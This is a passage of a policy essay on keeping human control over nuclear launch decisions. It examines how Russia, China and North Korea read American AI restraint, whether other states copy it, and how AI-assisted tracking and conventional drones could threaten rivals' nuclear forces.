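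On the public record, the dialogue does not cover nuclear command, although it could later. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues. The institute is starting a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

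Even a modest communication channel could provide some of the assurance that a promise alone does not. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Lonergan recounts that Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A caller could explain that a runaway program had caused a cyberattack on a command network, and the other side might believe him or at least wait for more evidence. The call would help only if the person who answered could still stop a launch.

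## How Russia, China and North Korea read American choices

If human control weakened American deterrence, there should be some sign of it in what rival governments say and build. Strategists in Moscow or Beijing might write that an American president would hesitate to retaliate, and their leaders might take risks on that assumption. The public record contains a little evidence of this in cases involving American allies. Much more often, Russia, China and North Korea say they fear that the United States could strike first and destroy their ability to respond.

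The public record is an imperfect guide to what Russian, Chinese and North Korean leaders believe. Governments write nuclear doctrine to frighten or reassure foreigners. Scholars and retired officers write more freely, but they don't make the decisions and may not know what their leaders think. A government that doubted American resolve might hide its doubts so that Washington wouldn't try to dispel them, or publicize them to unsettle American allies.

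### Russia

Russia has made no public promise to keep a human in control of nuclear use, and Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position on AI in nuclear forces. The closest thing to one came in December 2024, when Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a military newspaper that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason was that nobody had fully studied even the AI that his forces were introducing for routine work. He added that weapons of such "colossal power" needed constant human attention.

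Better technology might remove Karakaev's first reason but would not remove his second. Su and colleagues cite studies by Western institutes that also found broad agreement among Russian experts that people should stay at the centre of nuclear decisions. None of this is a commitment, but none of it suggests that Russian officers regard a human decision-maker as a weakness, in their own system or in the American one.

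Russian diplomats resist outside rules on military AI. In talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. It wants those talks to stay in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which *Statement by Russia* (2025) calls the best suited platform. In November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee adopted Russia's resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text, which North Korea co-sponsored, expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

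Some analysts suspect that Moscow wants to keep its options open in case AI brings a military advantage. They may be right, but a government that only disliked foreign scrutiny of its forces would act the same way, as the American, British and French votes against the 2025 UN resolution suggest.

The nuclear doctrine that Putin revised in November 2024 is more informative about Russia's fears. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if reliable data show that ballistic missiles are on their way, if an enemy attacks facilities that Russia needs in order to retaliate, or if conventional aggression critically threatens the state. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. The doctrine lists missile defences and long-range precision weapons among the dangers that Russian deterrence is supposed to counter. An opponent could destroy part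 of Russia's arsenal with precision weapons and use missile defences to stop the surviving missiles.

Russia has built weapons that reflect these fears. In 2018 Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, as one of several answers to American missile defence. Su and colleagues describe it as autonomous, though nothing public shows that it could start an attack without a human order. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an American diplomat complained that Russia had tested it while a UN disarmament committee was meeting. Poseidon makes sense for a government that expects the United States to try to block its retaliation, but it would not help one mainly interested in whether an American president might lose his nerve.

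One important exception is the Russian academic Sergey Karaganov, whom Vaddi mentions in ChinaTalk and who has called for using a nuclear weapon to restore the world's fear of nuclear weapons. In a 2023 essay, Karaganov stated the commitment problem in almost pure form, arguing that no sane American president would sacrifice an American city for a Polish one.

Karaganov bases his doubt on American interests, which have been obvious since de Gaulle raised the same point, and he learns nothing new about them from a promise of human control. He does not speak for the Russian government. Putin told him publicly in October 2023 that he saw no need to change the nuclear doctrine, though he did change it a year later. Still, the essay shows that the problem with extended deterrence is not only theoretical. An automated American threat might in principle impress someone who thinks like Karaganov,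 if he believed it was real and covered Poland.

### China

In September 2024, 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding blueprint for military AI that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it (GZERO Media, 2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower principle, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

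Beijing has said little in public about why it accepted one text and not the other. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that the Chinese are rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy. The simplest explanation is that the Lima wording leaves China free to use AI in warning and planning. China might also have preferred dealing with Washington as an equal to joining a declaration drafted by others, although in 2023 it endorsed the statement of an earlier summit in the same series. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that China abstained when the General Assembly voted in 2025 on human control over whole command systems. The abstention is consistent with the first explanation, but also with many others.

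China appears to be preparing to launch its nuclear missiles faster. Su and colleagues describe a growing network of warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and other radars that can detect stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese rocket force, claimed that China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. US officials cite China's hundreds of new missile silos as evidence that it may be moving towards launch on warning.

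China could be building silos so that it can fire its missiles before an attack lands, to make its forces more likely to survive an attack, or both. American planners may naturally expect the first reason, because they have long kept that option open for their own silo-based missiles. But Su and colleagues also list extra silos among the ways a state can make its forces more likely to survive, since an attacker has more targets to destroy. Yang's claim supports the American reading, but he was retired when he made it and had an obvious interest in making China's forces sound ready.

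On either reading, China worries about losing its missiles in a first strike. Su and colleagues have not found AI directly linked to China's new warning network, but they explain how this worry could lead China to add it. A government that fears missing a stealthy, precise attack may want software that catches faint signals, and may tolerate more false alarms in return. Lora Saalman, a co-author of the report, devoted a 2018 article on China's nuclear posture to this fear.

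Chinese experts have written about American AI in similar terms. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote that China and Russia increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. They thought it would threaten both countries' ability to retaliate once it matured. Others have warned that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and speed up arms races. Lu Chuanying, a former head of a cyberspace research centre in Shanghai, made a different point in 2025, arguing that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system's judgement in an emergency.

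Lu's argument counts against the view that AI makes deterrence look stronger. If Chinese leaders agree with Lu, they might consider an American command system full of machine learning less dependable. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether they agree. Chinese scholars also have reason to stress American threats, since doing so supports Beijing's case for expanding its own arsenal.

### North Korea

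North Korea comes closest to publicly threatening automated retaliation. A law it adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. But if a hostile attack endangers the system that controls them, the law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

The law does not explain what "automatically" means. It could mean that a computer launches the missiles, or that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim. Standing orders would be a kind of dead hand that the launch ban allows. North Korea has no reason to clarify. An enemy unsure whether officers would obey after Kim's death may find a machine more frightening, and the ambiguity lets Pyongyang get some of that deterrent effect without building one.

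The clause's purpose is easier to understand. South Korea has openly planned since 2016 to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons, and American forces could join in. In a highly personal dictatorship, killing the leader might seem like a way to prevent a nuclear war. Through the law, North Korea warns Washington and Seoul that killing him would start one. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first, including, as Su and colleagues point out, in response to an attack by a country that has none.

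North Korea's condition for retaliation is worryingly loose. The clause requires only that an attack endanger the command system, whereas Perimeter reportedly required signs of nuclear explosions. A conventional missile aimed at an army headquarters could meet that condition if the same building or cables also served the nuclear forces. An American commander might think he was fighting a conventional war while North Korean officers believed their orders to launch had come into effect.

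North Korea's law limits its own choices in advance to compensate for weaknesses that the United States doesn't share. North Korea has few long-range weapons, a leader whom its enemies might be able to find, and no submarine force comparable to the American one. The law therefore doesn't show that Pyongyang looks down on an opponent that refuses to bind itself in the same way. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop and also warned that a North Korean nuclear attack would bring the end of the regime. There is no public sign that Pyongyang took the warning less seriously because of the promise.

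### Whether restraint looks like weakness

China's conduct since 2022 gives little support to the idea that rivals might see a promise of human control as a sign that Washington is unwilling to fight a nuclear war. Xi accepted a commitment to human control for his own forces, which would be odd if he thought it made a government look timid. The evidence is only modest, because the commitment probably didn't require China to give up anything it wanted.

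Washington also gave up little by making the promise. McGuire recalls suggesting it in 2021 and finding Pentagon officials puzzled that anyone would want AI to make nuclear decisions. If foreign governments understood this, they had no reason to see the promise as a concession. McGuire also calls the idea of keeping AI out of NC3 altogether "profoundly wrong", and thinks AI will greatly benefit early warning. A rival that heard this from a supporter of the promise would be unlikely to conclude that Americans were giving up on military AI.

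At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI. According to CNews, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said this position served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Trump had boasted at the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else. Fu was talking about AI in general and trying to win over other governments. But he was complaining that the United States was too dominant and too unwilling to accept limits, which is hard to read as a charge of weakness.

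A warning ban or a full ban might look like weakness to a rival that expected AI to speed up American warning, but not to one that shared Lu's doubts. No official statement from any of the three governments appears to make clear which view it holds, and their views might change as they learn how well such software works in their own forces.

### Whether other countries copy it

Supporters of restraint hope that other nuclear powers will follow the American example. Vaddi says that Britain and France adopted versions of the American sentence in 2022, and that the United States then spent a couple of years seeking a statement from China. But the three allies submitted their joint paper in July 2022, three months before the Pentagon published its posture review, so they had probably agreed on the wording together.

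China's agreement is better evidence of American influence, because China seldom makes such statements and the United States had pressed for one. But China adopted only the narrowest part of the American promise, and only after negotiation. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul blueprint. Israel and North Korea, like Russia, have taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. North Korea passed its law on automatic retaliation only weeks after the three Western powers submitted their paper.

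Countries that are most afraid of losing their forces have the least reason to copy the United States in keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Saltini and Pan expect states that see themselves at a disadvantage to accept more risk from AI if it lets them decide faster. Geography can also force a country to decide quickly, and an American promise cannot give it more time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

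American restraint might still be useful because it avoids setting an example of automating nuclear forces. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could push states to automate more of theirs. If the United States announced that it needed a machine to guarantee retaliation, even with its submarines and many backups, a Russian or Chinese general who wanted one would find it much easier to argue for at home. This is a guess about bureaucratic politics, but it does not depend on foreign leaders admiring American restraint.

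### AI outside nuclear command

Rivals' fears of American AI mostly concern systems outside NC3. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. American intelligence about its position may be out of date, so destroying it could take two or three nuclear weapons. A conventional drone already circling nearby could strike as soon as an order came. The United States would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target, and Vaddi thinks this might eventually allow a smaller American arsenal.

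Beijing could see the same development as a way for the United States to disarm China without using nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers with one warhead each. American sensors can locate half of them at any moment, and a weapon aimed at a located launcher destroys it four times out of five. About 24 launchers would survive a surprise attack. If American missile defences could stop ten warheads, 14 would get through.

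Suppose AI allows the sensors to locate nine-tenths of the launchers. About 11 would survive, and the defences would stop ten warheads, leaving only one to get through. Better tracking would cut the country's retaliation by more than nine-tenths, because the defences could stop nearly all the surviving warheads. This is why Russian and Chinese complaints about precision weapons and missile defence so often go together. If Bundy was right, even one warhead on an American city might be enough to deter Washington, but a government that had to rely on a single warhead would be unlikely to feel secure.

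None of the five limits would change any number in this example. Intelligence agencies would run the tracking software, and conventional forces would fly the drones. The human-decision rule would not apply even if the drones chose their own targets, because it covers only nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan to destroy China's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region would then attack without his approval for each target. The president would have made a human decision, and probably an easier one than ordering a nuclear strike.

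American officials have given rivals material for such fears. In October 2024 the head of STRATCOM, as quoted by the Arms Control Association's director, said that AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". He presumably meant to advertise efficiency, but a Chinese planner could take the remark as confirmation that conventional and nuclear forces would work together in a first strike. Su and colleagues also cite a trial, reported in December 2023, in which Australia, Britain and the United States would use AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

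Su and colleagues recount that in 2024 and 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. The attacks came nowhere near disarming Russia, and Ukraine had its own reason to hit the bombers, which were attacking its cities. But the attacks showed that cheap conventional weapons could reach parts of a nuclear force. An American promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would not have protected the Russian aircraft.

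To address these fears, limits would have to cover surveillance, cyber operations and conventional strikes. Su and colleagues doubt that states will ban whole classes of AI weapon, and suggest rules of conduct instead. Their model is a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A modern version might restrict how AI-guided drones operate near submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

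Washington would find such rules much harder to accept than a ban on automated launch. Threatening an adversary's nuclear forces is part of American strategy, as Vaddi says, and AI could make that threat more effective. A rule that reassured Beijing or Moscow would take away a capability that American commanders want to use.
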